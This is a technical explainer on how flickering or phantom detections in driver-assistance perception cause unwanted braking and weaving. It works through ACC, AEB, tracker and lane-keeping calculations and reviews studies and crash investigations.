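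If the result is negative, the car brakes. The constants k₁ and k₂, called gains, set how strongly the car responds to a gap that differs from the desired one and to a difference in speed. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) uses a formula of the same form to model ACC in real cars. The desired gap usually grows with speed, so that the car stays a fixed time behind the vehicle ahead. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) describes this as the most common strategy and reports that the relevant standard recommends a time gap of 0.8 to 2.2 s.

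Suppose k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 0.5, the time gap is 1.8 s, and the designers cap ACC braking at 3.5 m/s². At 30 m/s the desired gap is 54 m. If a van is 54 m ahead and also travelling at 30 m/s, both terms are zero and the car holds its speed.

The AEB rule is simpler. The system brakes hard if the time to collision (TTC) is below a limit, here 1.2 s.

| What changes in the object list | ACC response | AEB response |
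|---|---|---|
| A stationary phantom appears 60 m ahead on an empty road | The formula asks for 14.4 m/s² of braking, and the cap allows 3.5 | TTC is 2 s, so no braking unless the phantom is still there at about 36 m |
| The van vanishes | The car speeds up if it is below its set speed | No object, so no braking |
| The van jumps 1 m closer in one frame (0.1 s) | 0.1 m/s² of braking for the gap, and up to 5 m/s² for the apparent closing speed, before the cap | TTC falls to 5.3 s, so no braking |

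The first row applies only if the ACC responds to stationary objects. The ISO standard for ACC systems (ISO, 2018) doesn't require them to react to stationary or slow-moving objects, and a system that ignores such objects would ignore this phantom too. But a moving phantom can also cause braking. For a false car 60 m ahead travelling at 22 m/s, the formula gives a deceleration of 3.4 m/s².

The car speeds up in the second row because an ACC also returns the car to its set speed. *Physics-augmented models to simulate commercial adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems* (2021) models this with a third gain, which multiplies the difference between the set speed and the car's own speed. If the driver has set 33 m/s and that gain is 0.3, losing detection of the van produces an acceleration of 0.9 m/s². Half a second of this adds less than 0.5 m/s, so the car needs little braking when the system detects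 the van again.

Detecting the van again can do more harm than losing it. If the software treats the van as a new object and assumes it is stationary until its speed has been measured, the formula briefly outputs a braking demand of 15 m/s². The van is real and its detected position is correct, but the driver sees no reason for the car to brake.

### What a filter leaves of a jump

In the third row, the 1 m error in the gap hardly matters, but the resulting error in speed does. Software that calculates speed from two successive distances divides 1 m by 0.1 s and gets 10 m/s. At 30 frames a second, the same jump would give 30 m/s.

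Whether a jump in measured distance triggers AEB depends on its size relative to the gap. With a time-to-collision limit of 1.2 s, ten frames a second and no real closing speed, the jump has to exceed one thirteenth of the gap. That is 4.2 m for a van 54 m ahead, but only 0.9 m for a car 12 m ahead in city traffic. Camera distance errors are smaller at short range, which partly offsets the lower threshold.

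A tracking filter greatly reduces such jumps because it corrects its estimates by only part of the difference between the predicted and measured distance. A typical filter running at ten frames a second might correct the distance by 40% of the difference and the closing speed by 1 m/s for every metre of difference.

If the van appears 1 m closer for a single frame, the filter outputs a closing speed of 1.0 m/s instead of 10 m/s, then 0.5 and 0.15 m/s in the next two frames. The ACC formula then gives about 0.5 m/s² of braking, which few drivers would notice. If the van continues to appear 1 m closer, the false closing speed peaks at 1.65 m/s in the third frame and then fades.

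The same filter also reduces the effect of the larger jump from the first section, where the measured distance to a van drops from 60 m to 52 m in one frame while the car closes on it at 5 m/s. Without a filter, the TTC would fall to 0.65 s and trigger AEB. With the filter, the TTC is 4.5 s, and it stays near or above 3 s even if the false distance persists. The ACC might still brake at its cap for part of a second.

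The filter responds to real changes just as slowly. If the closing speed actually rises by 10 m/s, the filter's estimate rises by only 5.7 m/s after four frames.

### How long a phantom has to last

When a false object appears and disappears, the filter has no true distance to return to, so the effect depends on how long the later stages act on the object. If a car is travelling at 30 m/s and a phantom stationary object appears 60 m ahead, the planner commands the 7.5 m/s² of deceleration needed to stop in time, as in the first section. This example assumes that the planner holds that command for as long as the object is detected, and that braking builds up and releases at 10 m/s³.

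If the phantom lasts 0.3 s, braking climbs to 3 m/s² and falls to zero over another 0.3 s, so the car loses 0.9 m/s (2 mph). If the phantom lasts 1 s, braking reaches 7.5 m/s² after 0.75 s, stays there for 0.25 s and takes 0.75 s to release, so the car loses 7.5 m/s (17 mph).

A phantom that lasts t seconds slows the car by 10 × t² m/s if t is at most 0.75, and by 7.5 × t m/s if t is longer. Brief errors therefore reduce speed very little, because the braking force has no time to build up. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for the ACC's cap of 3.5 m/s².

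| Phantom lasts | Frames | Speed lost at 7.5 m/s² | Speed lost at 3.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1 | 0.1 m/s (0.2 mph) | 0.1 m/s (0.2 mph) |
| 0.3 s | 3 | 0.9 m/s (2 mph) | 0.9 m/s (2 mph) |
| 0.5 s | 5 | 2.5 m/s (6 mph) | 1.8 m/s (4 mph) |
| 1 s | 10 | 7.5 m/s (17 mph) | 3.5 m/s (8 mph) |
| 2 s | 20 | 15 m/s (34 mph) | 7 m/s (16 mph) |

Holding the demand at 7.5 m/s² is a simplification. The car covers about 22 m while braking builds up, so by then it would need nearly 10 m/s² to stop before the phantom. If the planner updated its demand, the car would lose somewhat more speed.

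Drivers in the Tesla inquiry typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph. On these assumptions, a phantom would have to last 0.7 to 1.2 s at the higher braking level, or 1.3 to 2.6 s at the lower one, to slow a car that much. A single flicker of one to three frames is far too short. So if perception caused these slowdowns, the false object probably lasted most of a second or more, kept coming back, or remained in a later stage after the detector had dropped it.

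Korbmacher and colleagues cite a track test of five cars from four makers in which adaptive cruise control (ACC) took 1.7 to 2.5 s to respond to the car ahead. If ACC responds to phantoms equally slowly, a 0.3 s error would end before the car reacted. But the test measured responses to real vehicles changing speed, and an obstacle that appears suddenly could trigger a faster response.

A phantom object that repeatedly disappears and returns can cause a large slowdown if the brakes release more slowly than they build up. Suppose the phantom appears in every other frame. If braking builds up and releases at 10 m/s³, it rises to 1 m/s² and returns to zero in each cycle, and the car loses only 1 m/s in two seconds. If braking releases at 5 m/s³ instead, each cycle ends with 0.5 m/s² more braking than the one before. After two seconds the car has lost 5.8 m/s, and it loses another 2.5 m/s while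 the brakes release, for a total of about 18 mph. Designers may well choose a slow release for comfort, since releasing the brakes abruptly makes the car lurch.

### What a tracker's memory does

Most trackers keep an object for a while after the detector stops reporting it. This is useful when the object is real, as *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) shows by calculating how many frames a detector can miss before a car hits a stopped vehicle ahead.

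The simulated car approaches at 11.1 m/s (40 km/h), brakes gently at 2.01 m/s², and can brake at no more than 2.86 m/s², which is very low for a road car. The shortest dangerous interruption in braking, calculated from simulation and basic physics, lasts 0.48 s and starts 19.65 m from the stopped vehicle, when the car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. If its perception system wrongly reports a clear road during that time, the car accelerates at 3.02 m/s² and reaches about 9.4 m/s, with about 15.5 m left. It needs 15.4 m to stop at full braking, so any longer interruption means a crash.

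At ten frames a second, 0.48 s rounds up to five frames. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so braking isn't interrupted until then. The shortest dangerous run is therefore 9 + 5 = 14 consecutive misses, or 1.4 s without a detection.

Salay and colleagues then estimated how likely this was for a lidar detector called PointPillars. It missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from uncrowded scenes. To be cautious, they counted any approach with at least 14 misses as dangerous, even if the misses were not consecutive, and allowed for sampling error. This gave a probability of at most about 1 in 10,000 per approach.

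The estimate assumes that misses are independent. If they were, the probability of 14 consecutive misses at a 5.2% miss rate would be about 10⁻¹⁸. In practice, as Salay and colleagues acknowledge, misses of an unusual vehicle tend to come in runs. Almost all of the real risk comes from these runs, so an average miss rate is a poor measure of it.

The same memory can prolong a phantom. If the detector reports a false object for 0.3 s and this tracker accepts it, the tracker may keep it for up to another 0.9 s. If the planner brakes for all 1.2 s, the speed loss in the earlier example rises from 2 mph to 20 mph. A brief flicker could cause a slowdown as large as those in the Tesla complaints if the tracker confirms new objects quickly and drops them slowly. It isn't publicly known whether Tesla's software worked this way in 2021. A planner can reduce the effect by giving less weight to an object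 that the detector no longer reports.

### Noise that passes through, and cycles that sustain themselves

Repeated braking can arise in two ways. In the simpler one, perception noise passes through to the brakes. Glare or a detection score near the threshold makes the object list flicker, the brakes respond with some delay and smoothing, and the braking stops when the flicker stops. The car's own motion is not essential to this process.

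In a self-sustaining cycle, braking causes the next change in perception. When the car brakes, its nose dips, which changes the camera's view and makes the false object vanish. The car then releases the brakes or accelerates, its nose rises, and the object reappears.

Suppose a patch of glare looks like an obstacle when the camera is level, but not when braking above 2 m/s² has tipped it down. It takes 0.3 s for a change in the view to reach the brakes, which again build up and release at 10 m/s³. One cycle then runs as follows:

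1. Braking starts and passes 2 m/s² after 0.2 s. The object vanishes.
2. Because of the delay, braking continues to build until 0.5 s, when it reaches 5 m/s².
3. The brakes release. At 0.8 s braking falls below 2 m/s² and the object returns.
4. Braking reaches zero at 1.0 s, and the new brake command arrives at 1.1 s.

The car loses 2.5 m/s in each cycle, or about 17 mph over three cycles, although nothing on the road has changed. Each cycle lasts roughly a second, depending on the delay and how quickly the brakes respond. Noise that passes through can be much faster, up to five cycles a second at ten frames a second, but the brakes smooth out most of it.

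Errors in the estimated distance to a real vehicle can also make the car brake and release repeatedly. The camera in the previous section judges distance by how far below the horizon a van's tyres appear. If braking tips the car's nose down by 0.2° and the software doesn't correct for it, a van 60 m away seems to be 71 m away. The car then eases off the brakes, its nose rises, the van seems closer again, and the car brakes again.

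Engineers can tell these two kinds apart by driving the same stretch with the perception software running but its brake commands disconnected. Flicker from glare or noise will still appear, but a self-sustaining cycle can't start. Replaying a recording isn't enough, because the recorded images already show the car's nose dipping. Such a cycle doesn't appear in any of the recall filings described earlier, so it remains possible but undocumented in production cars.

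The ACC formula can also oscillate on its own, even with perfect perception. Korbmacher and colleagues give the condition for avoiding this after a single disturbance, which for the formula above is (k₁ × time gap + k₂)² ≥ 4 × k₁. The example gains meet this condition, since the left side is 0.46 and the right side is 0.40. Gains that fail it would make the car overshoot and swing back. But with k₁ = 0.1, each full cycle takes about 20 s or longer, which is much too slow to explain a sharp loss of speed over one to three seconds.

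Following cars can enlarge a slowdown even when their own perception is correct. Korbmacher and colleagues describe an experiment with a line of eight cars in which a 6 mph disturbance grew to 19 mph by the end of the line. The last car slowed below its ACC's minimum operating speed. All seven ACC vehicles the researchers tested amplified disturbances at every setting. A mild phantom slowdown at the front of such a line could therefore force much harder braking farther back, where each car is responding to a real vehicle.

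### What happens in simulation

The most direct test of false and flickering detections is *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, a December 2025 preprint by Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl. They simulated six driving situations, including following on a highway, cut-ins and a parked vehicle partly blocking the lane. The AEB had a TTC limit of 1.2 s, and the ACC kept a time gap of at least 1.8 s.

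The experimenters first ran each situation 120 times without added errors, for a total of 720 baseline runs. Emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of these runs, always for a real hazard, and braking never oscillated. They then repeated the situations while inserting errors into the perception output.

A phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. Only 27.4% of these phantoms lasted 0.3 s or longer, and in the worked example, braking for 0.3 s slows the car by only 2 mph. Yet deceleration peaked above 6.5 m/s² in 29.4% of the false braking events, so at least a few of the shorter phantoms must have caused hard braking. The simulated deceleration must have built up faster than 10 m/s³ or continued after the phantom vanished. The second explanation fits the preprint's description of emergency braking as an irreversible decision.

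When Ganiuly and colleagues made detections alternate between consecutive frames, braking oscillated in 52.4% of runs, and in 61.2% of runs where another vehicle cut in. They defined oscillation as repeated switches between speeding up and slowing down, by more than 2 m/s², within 1.5 s. Average jerk was 2.7 times the baseline. Because the experimenters imposed the alternation, these results are evidence that noise passes from detection to braking, but they don't show that a car can sustain such a cycle by itself.

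The preprint also tests the opposite error, in which the vehicle ahead disappears from the object list. When it disappeared for more than 0.4 s, the simulated car crashed in 27.3% of highway runs. The car treated the returning vehicle as new and braked 0.6 s late on average. The tracker that Salay and colleagues modelled keeps an object through eight missed frames, so their car would not have lost the vehicle during a 0.4 s gap. Speeds and brakes also differed, so the crash rates aren't comparable, but the contrast suggests how much it matters how long a tracker keeps an undetected object.

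Ganiuly and colleagues then added three safeguards to the controllers, without changing the perception software.

| Safeguard | Effect |
|---|---|
| Require an obstacle in three consecutive frames before emergency braking | 63.7% fewer false emergency stops when phantoms were present |
| Limit how quickly the brake command can change | Average jerk down 41.2%; oscillation eliminated in 78.5% of affected runs |
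| Reduce speed when perception becomes unstable | Highway crashes after a vehicle vanished down from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs; travel time up 6.8% |
| All three | 68.9% fewer collisions and 54.1% fewer false emergency braking events overall |

If the reduction applied equally to highway runs with a phantom, the first safeguard would still leave false emergency braking in about 15% of them. The third safeguard slows the car when its software's output is uncertain, even if the road is clear. A driver could easily experience this as mild phantom braking, but the study counted only false emergency braking. All three safeguards together cut false braking by less than the three-frame rule did alone. The safeguards may have interfered with each other, or the two percentages may cover different sets of runs.

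Besides relying on injected errors, the study used deliberately simple controllers, whereas a production system would normally have better tracking and more checks.

The preprint's figures are also inconsistent. It puts peak deceleration in the baseline runs at no more than 6.0 m/s², but later reports that 4.8% of baseline events exceeded 6.5 m/s². It reports emergency braking in 6.1% of baseline runs, although the lowest TTC in those runs was 1.6 s, which should not have triggered an AEB with a 1.2 s limit. It also cites an article about single-photon lidar for its AEB rule. The direction of the effects is believable because simple arithmetic predicts most of them, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

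*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports errors that came from the perception software itself. It covers 1,200 simulated drives with Apollo, an open-source driving system, 11 of which had bad outcomes. In one, Apollo decided to brake for an obstacle that didn't exist. In another, it detected a pedestrian only intermittently until about 0.5 s before hitting them. One needless stop is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that a complete driving system can brake in response to its own false detection.

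Nascimento and colleagues compared how different perception errors affected collisions when a simulated car crossed a junction through gaps in traffic. Missed vehicles raised the odds of a collision to 5.2 times the baseline, and phantom vehicles raised them to 2.2 times.

Duration mattered here too. Delaying the perception output by 0.29 s had no clear effect on collisions, but a 0.58 s delay tripled the odds of one. The share of time in error also mattered. Errors with a probability of 1% or 5% made no significant difference, but at 50% the odds of a collision were 8.5 times the baseline.

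But the intermittent errors in this study were very short. The software drew a new random number every 14.5 ms, so even at an error probability of 50%, an error lasted about 29 ms on average, less than a third of the time between frames at ten frames a second. Based on the braking calculation above, errors that brief should hardly change a car's speed, yet intermittent errors more than doubled the odds of a collision.

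The controller's design probably explains much of this. It repeatedly looks for the nearest safe gap in the crossing traffic and adjusts the throttle and brakes to arrive in the middle of it. A missing or phantom vehicle can make it choose a different gap, which can require a very different speed. A planner that switches between plans can therefore turn a small, brief error into a large change in its commands, whereas the ACC formula responds in proportion to the error. Smooth brakes help less if the flicker has changed the plan.

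## Can unstable outputs make a car steer erratically?

Unstable perception can make a car swerve or weave, but well-documented road cases are few, and none proves that flicker was the cause. The phantom slowdowns in the Tesla inquiry did not take the cars out of their lanes. Steering has little room for error, though, because a car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has only 0.85 m on each side.

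### From a lane line to the steering wheel

A simple lane-keeping controller picks a target point on the road ahead, usually midway between the lane lines, and steers along the arc that leads there. If the target is L ahead and y to the side, the arc's curvature (one divided by its radius) is 2y/L². The sideways acceleration is the curvature times the speed squared, and the angle of the front wheels is approximately the curvature times the wheelbase.

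Suppose a car at 30 m/s follows the left-hand line at a fixed distance, and the software suddenly places that line 0.5 m to the side at a point 20 m ahead. The path to the new position has a curvature of 2 × 0.5 / 20² = 0.0025 per metre, so the sideways acceleration is 30² × 0.0025 = 2.25 m/s². Passengers would notice that on a straight road. With a wheelbase of 2.9 m, the front wheels turn by only 0.4°, or about 6° at the steering wheel if the steering ratio is 15 to 1. A car that steers for the midpoint between the lines would respond half as strongly.

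The formula divides by the square of the distance to the target, so at 40 m the same 0.5 m jump produces only 0.56 m/s². But a car that aims farther ahead also corrects a real drift more slowly.

As with braking, brief errors have little effect. If the line jumps for a single frame (0.1 s) and the steering responds instantly, the car moves less than 5 cm off course. If the error lasts a second, the car moves almost 0.4 m, nearly half the room it has.

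### How delay causes weaving

The car steers according to where it was when the camera took the image. Processing, filtering and the steering motor all add delay, so the car keeps turning for a moment after it has reached the right position, and then has to turn back. The table shows how the controller above responds at 30 m/s, with a 20 m look-ahead, when its target moves 0.5 m sideways and stays there.

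| Total delay | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The car overshoots by 2 cm and settles |
| 0.2 s | It overshoots by about 4 cm |
| 0.3 s | It overshoots by about 18 cm, swings about 14 cm too far the other way, and takes several more swings to settle |
| More than 0.35 s | Each swing is larger than the one before |

In this example, the car takes 0.67 s to reach its target point, and the limit on delay is about half that. Near the limit, each full swing takes just under two seconds. One jump in a lane line can start the weaving, which can then continue, like the self-sustaining braking cycle, even if every later frame is correct. A filter that steadies the lane lines also adds delay, so too much smoothing could replace twitching with weaving.

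### Switching between two plans

Switching between plans, which probably magnified brief errors in the simulated junction crossings, can also affect steering. Suppose an object lies in the road 40 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. The car can pass it 1.5 m to the left, which the planner scores 0.51, or 1.5 m to the right, which it scores 0.49. If the object's estimated position shifts by 10 cm, the right-hand plan may score higher, and the target path moves 3 m to the right.

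Either plan is safe at first and needs only 0.4 m/s² of sideways acceleration. But if the planner switches between them every frame or two, the left and right commands largely cancel, and the car drives almost straight at the object. After two seconds of this switching, the object is only 10 m away, and passing it on either side takes about 6.8 m/s², which is an emergency swerve.

A plan that lasts only a moment may not change the car's path, as with Uber's plan to steer around Herzberg in Tempe.

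In *Don't Shake the Wheel*, Song, Jia and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in end-to-end driving systems, which learn to plan a path directly from sensor data. Some of these systems output a single path, which can be a risky compromise between two sensible ones. Others generate several candidates and follow the one with the highest score. This avoids the compromise, but the top-scoring path can change from frame to frame, especially if something briefly hides an important object.

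The MomAD system generates 18 candidate paths, six each for turning left, turning right and going straight. It selects the one closest to its previous plan, measured by the largest gap between the two paths. It then combines that candidate with information from the previous frame, generates a new set of paths and follows the highest-scoring one, so the previous plan influences the final choice but doesn't determine it.

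### Measuring whether plans agree

To measure stability, Song and colleagues introduced trajectory prediction consistency (TPC), the distance in metres between the current plan and the previous one over the period that both cover. A lower TPC means the plans are more stable. The printed formula divides the square root of the summed squared differences by the number of trajectories. This would make TPC shrink as the dataset grows, so the reported values are probably averages of the distances for individual trajectories.

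MomAD was tested on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives annotated every half second. Most of the drives are straight, so the tests also used a selection of 17 scenes with turns, containing 680 samples. The table compares MomAD with SparseDrive, the planner it builds on, in those turns.

| Measure | SparseDrive | MomAD |
|---|---|---|
| TPC at 1 s | 0.34 m | 0.32 m |
| TPC at 3 s | 1.33 m | 1.05 m |
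| TPC at 6 s | 2.90 m | 1.93 m |
| Collision rate of the plans at 6 s | 2.57% | 2.31% |

The abstract states a 26% reduction in collisions, but the collision rate fell by 0.26 percentage points, or about 10%. Consistency improved mostly in the distant part of the plan and barely improved in the first second or so, which the steering mainly follows. Using two past frames gave slightly worse consistency than using one.

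Replaying these recordings can't show whether a car would have weaved, because the plans never move the car. TPC also combines differences in speed with differences in direction, and a planner that kept repeating the same wrong path would get an excellent score.

A simulator avoids the first of these problems because the car follows its own plans. On 220 simulated routes, MomAD's method raised the success rate of an older planner, VAD, from 15.0% to 17.4% and its smoothness score from 46.0 to 49.3. This suggests that steadier plans make driving somewhat smoother, although the car still failed on more than four routes in five.

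Newer systems have improved on MomAD's consistency, but only slightly at the longest prediction horizon. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) reports a TPC of 1.04 m at 4 s and 1.60 m at 6 s on the full nuScenes validation set, compared with 1.19 m and 1.61 m for MomAD.

Consistency can also be harmful when the old plan no longer applies. If the navigation command changes from straight ahead to left, a remembered plan pulls the car the wrong way. *MomADv2* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a past plan only if it followed the same command and came from a continuous run of frames. Its reported average collision rate for six-second plans is 15.6% lower than MomAD's.

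The most worrying result comes from *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), which trained a planner on a wider range of scored paths. In a test with 5,462 computer-rendered continuations of real scenes, the planner's overall score rose from 50.8 to 56.1, but its score for consistency between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3. The training rewarded each path separately, so it gave no reward for staying with a good path once the planner had chosen one. Developers who look only at the overall score could easily make plans less consistent without noticing.

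Successive plans can also have inconsistent speeds. *CodeWAM* (2026) uses its previous plan as a reference when it replans every half second. In a single published example, its planned speeds stay compatible over three updates, while two other planners exceed the limit for inconsistency. The example compares plans, not the measured motion of a car.

### Swerving and weaving on real roads

The best official evidence comes from a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot was following another car at about 65 mph towards a gore, the paved triangle that separates a highway from an exit lane. According to the NTSB, the lane-keeping function, Autosteer, turned the steering wheel 5.6° to the left 5.9 seconds before impact. That is close to the 6° in the worked example. Two seconds later the car was fully inside the gore. Its cruise control no longer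 detected a vehicle ahead and accelerated towards the set speed of 75 mph. The car hit a damaged crash cushion at 71 mph, killing the driver, who was probably distracted by a phone game.

The line between the car's lane and the gore was worn, while the line on the far side of the gore was easier to see. Tesla's engineers suspected that Autosteer had briefly lost its prediction of the lane lines, identified a stronger line on the left, or both. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* quotes the NTSB as saying the car "lost acquisition of lane lines" and regained a high-confidence line on the right about 3.5 seconds before impact. By then the car was near the middle of the gore and was tracking the gore's two edges as if they marked a lane.

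The momentary loss looks like flicker, but the error was steady once the car began following the wrong lines. The NTSB blamed limitations in the vision software but said the exact reason was unknown. It couldn't determine whether bright sunlight had affected the camera. The logs show how the car steered, but the explanation depends partly on Tesla's interpretation.

Investigators found that Autosteer had also steered left on two earlier mornings, 27 February and 19 March, apparently in the same area, and that the driver had corrected it within two seconds each time. This makes a random glitch less likely and suggests that something about the location caused the software's error. However, the records had no GPS positions to confirm the location, and investigators may have missed other incidents because they checked only one hour on each of 15 days.

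Driver-assistance systems have made cars weave in road tests. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, drove five cars over three hills whose crests hid the lane lines beyond. IIHS (2018) reports that a 2016 Tesla Model S swerved left and right at the crests until it found its place in the lane, and rarely warned the driver to take over. It stayed in its lane in only 5 of 18 runs, compared with 17 of 18 for a 2018 Tesla Model 3 with newer software and 15 of 18 for a Mercedes-Benz E-Class.

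The link to lane perception is convincing because the swerving happened where the lines disappeared from view. But this isn't strictly flicker, since the view really did change. Without internal logs, the test also can't separate the effects of lost lines from those of a poorly tuned controller, and the results cover only cars from 2016 to 2018. The Model 3 steered steadily but still slowed unexpectedly 12 times in 180 miles, and seven of those slowdowns coincided with tree shadows.

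In *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenLKA, a collection of drives in production cars with lane-keeping. On fairly straight roads with clear lines, cars stayed within 0.2 m of the lane centre and steered smoothly. On a pale road with white lines, one car's lane detection failed. The car drifted 0.4 m to the right, then 0.8 m to the left towards a passing truck, and the driver took over.

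That case fits the pattern of a lane line that comes and goes. But Wang and colleagues also describe a Hyundai that ran wide by 1.2 m in a sharp bend, probably because of built-in limits on steering force or speed. Leaving the centre of the lane therefore does not by itself show that perception failed.

*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) looked for a statistical link in 39,800 seconds of OpenLKA driving, covering 13 car models from three manufacturers. A separate windscreen camera estimated each car's position and how confidently its software could detect the lane. The analysis covers moments when the car's display showed the lane as detected and the driver was applying little force to the steering wheel. The table shows what happened in the three seconds after those moments.

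| Separate camera's confidence | Typical variation in lane position | Position varied by more than 50 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.2 cm | 6% of cases |
| Low | 12.2 cm | 46% of cases |

After adjusting for speed, bends and car model, Yang and colleagues still found about 60% more variation in position when confidence was low. On straight roads, position varied by more than 50 cm in 36% of the low-confidence cases and 3% of the others.

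The same camera supplied both the confidence and the position, which weakens the finding. When the camera detects the lines poorly, its estimate of the car's position also becomes noisier, so some of the apparent movement may be measurement error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the difference was just as large in daylight and on clear markings. The choice of recordings is also a problem, because they came from a subset that Wang and colleagues had assembled from drives in which the lane-keeping disengaged or this type of camera software reported a deviation of more than 0.25 m. Noisy position estimates could therefore have helped to put a recording in the sample. An independent measure of position, such as precise satellite positioning matched to a lane map, would show how much the cars really moved.

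## Which designs damp the effect, and what do they cost?

Engineers can damp an unstable output in the detector, the tracker, the planner or the brakes. Most methods wait for more evidence or respond more weakly while the evidence is poor, so they also delay or weaken the response to some real hazards. Others gather extra evidence, which takes computing power. Almost none of these methods work against an error that stays the same in every frame.

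### Steadier perception

OccLinker, Yu and colleagues' add-on for occupancy networks, leaves the original network unchanged. It stores image features from earlier frames and subtracts successive camera images to detect motion. A small second network relates this history to the current frame and corrects the original network's scores for each cube of space.

The add-on needs only 105 MB of memory and 0.01 s per frame. When Yu and colleagues attached it to a network that uses only the current frame, the overlap between predicted and actual occupied space rose from 31.5% to 33.1%. Predictions for moving objects, such as cars and pedestrians, also became more consistent, but their accuracy slipped from 18.4% to 18.3%.

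It is easy to make predictions more consistent if accuracy is allowed to fall. Yu and colleagues also tried a simple filter that blends each new prediction with earlier ones. At a very heavy setting, the consistency score for moving objects rose from 58 to 89 out of 100, but average accuracy across classes fell from 20.3% to 11.8%. A perfect consistency score would be wrong, because predictions should change as a moving van leaves some cubes and enters others.

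A milder filter that first corrects for the car's own motion did much better. Its consistency score for moving objects was 61.7, slightly above OccLinker's 60.6, and it lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points. OccLinker was still more accurate, but a carmaker could apparently get as much consistency for moving objects without training a network.

Using more past keyframes didn't help OccLinker much. Accuracy was best with one, consistency was slightly better with two, and both declined with three. Sudden changes in brightness, such as at the end of a tunnel, remain a problem because they alter every pixel in the subtracted images.

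Taherin and colleagues instead fill gaps in the object list. When the detector misses an object that their software, Albireo, has already confirmed, Albireo outputs the position a Kalman filter predicts. It does this for at most two frames in a row, and only if the last real detection scored at least 0.5.

In pilot tests, windows of 5 or 8 frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes stayed in the output. The test video ran at five frames a second, so two frames lasted 0.4 s and eight lasted 1.6 s. Taherin and colleagues advise defining the window as a short length of time rather than a fixed number of frames, so a 0.4 s window would be four frames at ten frames a second.

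The gain is smaller than the comparison in the first section suggests, because the versions without gap-filling also lost accuracy by skipping frames. Albireo skips about a fifth of the frames to save energy. The same detector scored 0.609 when it ran on every frame without Albireo, so the full system's 0.617 is an improvement of less than 0.01. The rule can also prolong phantom braking slightly, because a false object that the software has confirmed can stay for two more frames.

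Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, spend extra computation only where it could change the car's action. Their software first runs a detector on a small version of the camera image and passes the results to a braking controller. The controller can keep going, slow down (at 1 m/s² or more) or brake hard (at 3.5 m/s² or more). The software then uses a higher resolution to re-examine two parts of the image:

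- the detections on which the current braking decision depends
- the places where an undetected object would call for harder braking

If the new detections change the decision, the software checks again, for up to three rounds. For example, a blurry patch in the small image might look like a stopped car, so the software decides to brake hard. Without waiting for another frame, it then examines that patch in more detail and cancels the braking if it no longer detects a car.

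On three sets of recorded drives, this method chose the same action as high-resolution detection over the whole image in 97.5 to 98.7% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. It had little room to do better, because shifting the image by a single pixel, a change no driver could see, altered the high-resolution system's decision in 0.8 to 1.3% of frames. At ten frames a second, that would be a different decision roughly every ten seconds.

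The second look also reduced false braking. On the nuScenes recordings, 71% of the method's braking episodes were justified, compared with 61% for whole-image detection. It caught slightly fewer of the episodes in which the car needed to brake, 67% against 69%. Re-examining existing detections helped more than searching for missed objects. A combined score for false and missed braking, where higher is better, fell from 69 to 49 without the re-examination and to 62 without the search.

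Pham and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the car's braking affected the images it processed next. Their method started unnecessary hard braking 3.07 times per run, compared with 3.97 times for whole-image detection. That is still far too often for a real car, although the simulated version lacked the trained components that estimate distance and closing speed. The method also can't correct a mistake that the high-resolution detector makes as well, such as classifying a shadow as a car.

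### Confirming and dropping tracks

Track confirmation holds back new objects, and the tracker's memory keeps existing ones through missed detections. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes tuning the length of that memory to the scene.

Trackers vary widely in how many detections they require before accepting an object and how long they keep it without new ones. *SWTrack* (2024) starts a track after two detections and deletes it after four frames without one. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) requires five detections and a track at least 0.5 s old to confirm an object. It keeps a confirmed object for 0.5 s after the last detection so that the object survives a gap, but drops an unconfirmed one after 0.2 s to clear brief false objects.

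A miss is stronger evidence against a track when the detector is good, but simple counting weights all misses equally. *BASE* (2023) therefore keeps a running ratio of the evidence for and against each track. A miss multiplies the ratio by 0.1 if the detector normally finds 90% of real objects, and by 0.5 if it finds only half. The tracker confirms an object when the ratio rises above one threshold and discards it when the ratio falls below another.

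Other designs start a track without waiting. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Modal, Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) trains a network to estimate whether an unmatched detection is real, and starts a track if the score exceeds 0.5. This method can reject a false object that looks wrong and admit a real one at once. But it brings back part of the original problem, because adding a new object to the list again depends on a single score.

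### A worked example: three detections in five frames

Suppose a detector reports a false object at one spot in 5% of frames, and the tracker confirms an object after three detections in five frames. If the errors are independent, the probability that a window of five frames contains at least three false detections is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%.

The rule cuts the false-positive rate by a factor of about 43. But at ten frames a second, a window still meets the rule every 86 seconds on average, so a road with several such spots would regularly produce false objects.

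The main drawback is delay. The third detection comes at least 0.2 s after the first, and a car at 30 m/s travels 6 m in that time. If the detector finds the object only in every other frame, the delay doubles to 0.4 s, or 12 m. A real object that the detector finds half the time, such as a distant pedestrian in the dark, meets the rule in only half of all windows.

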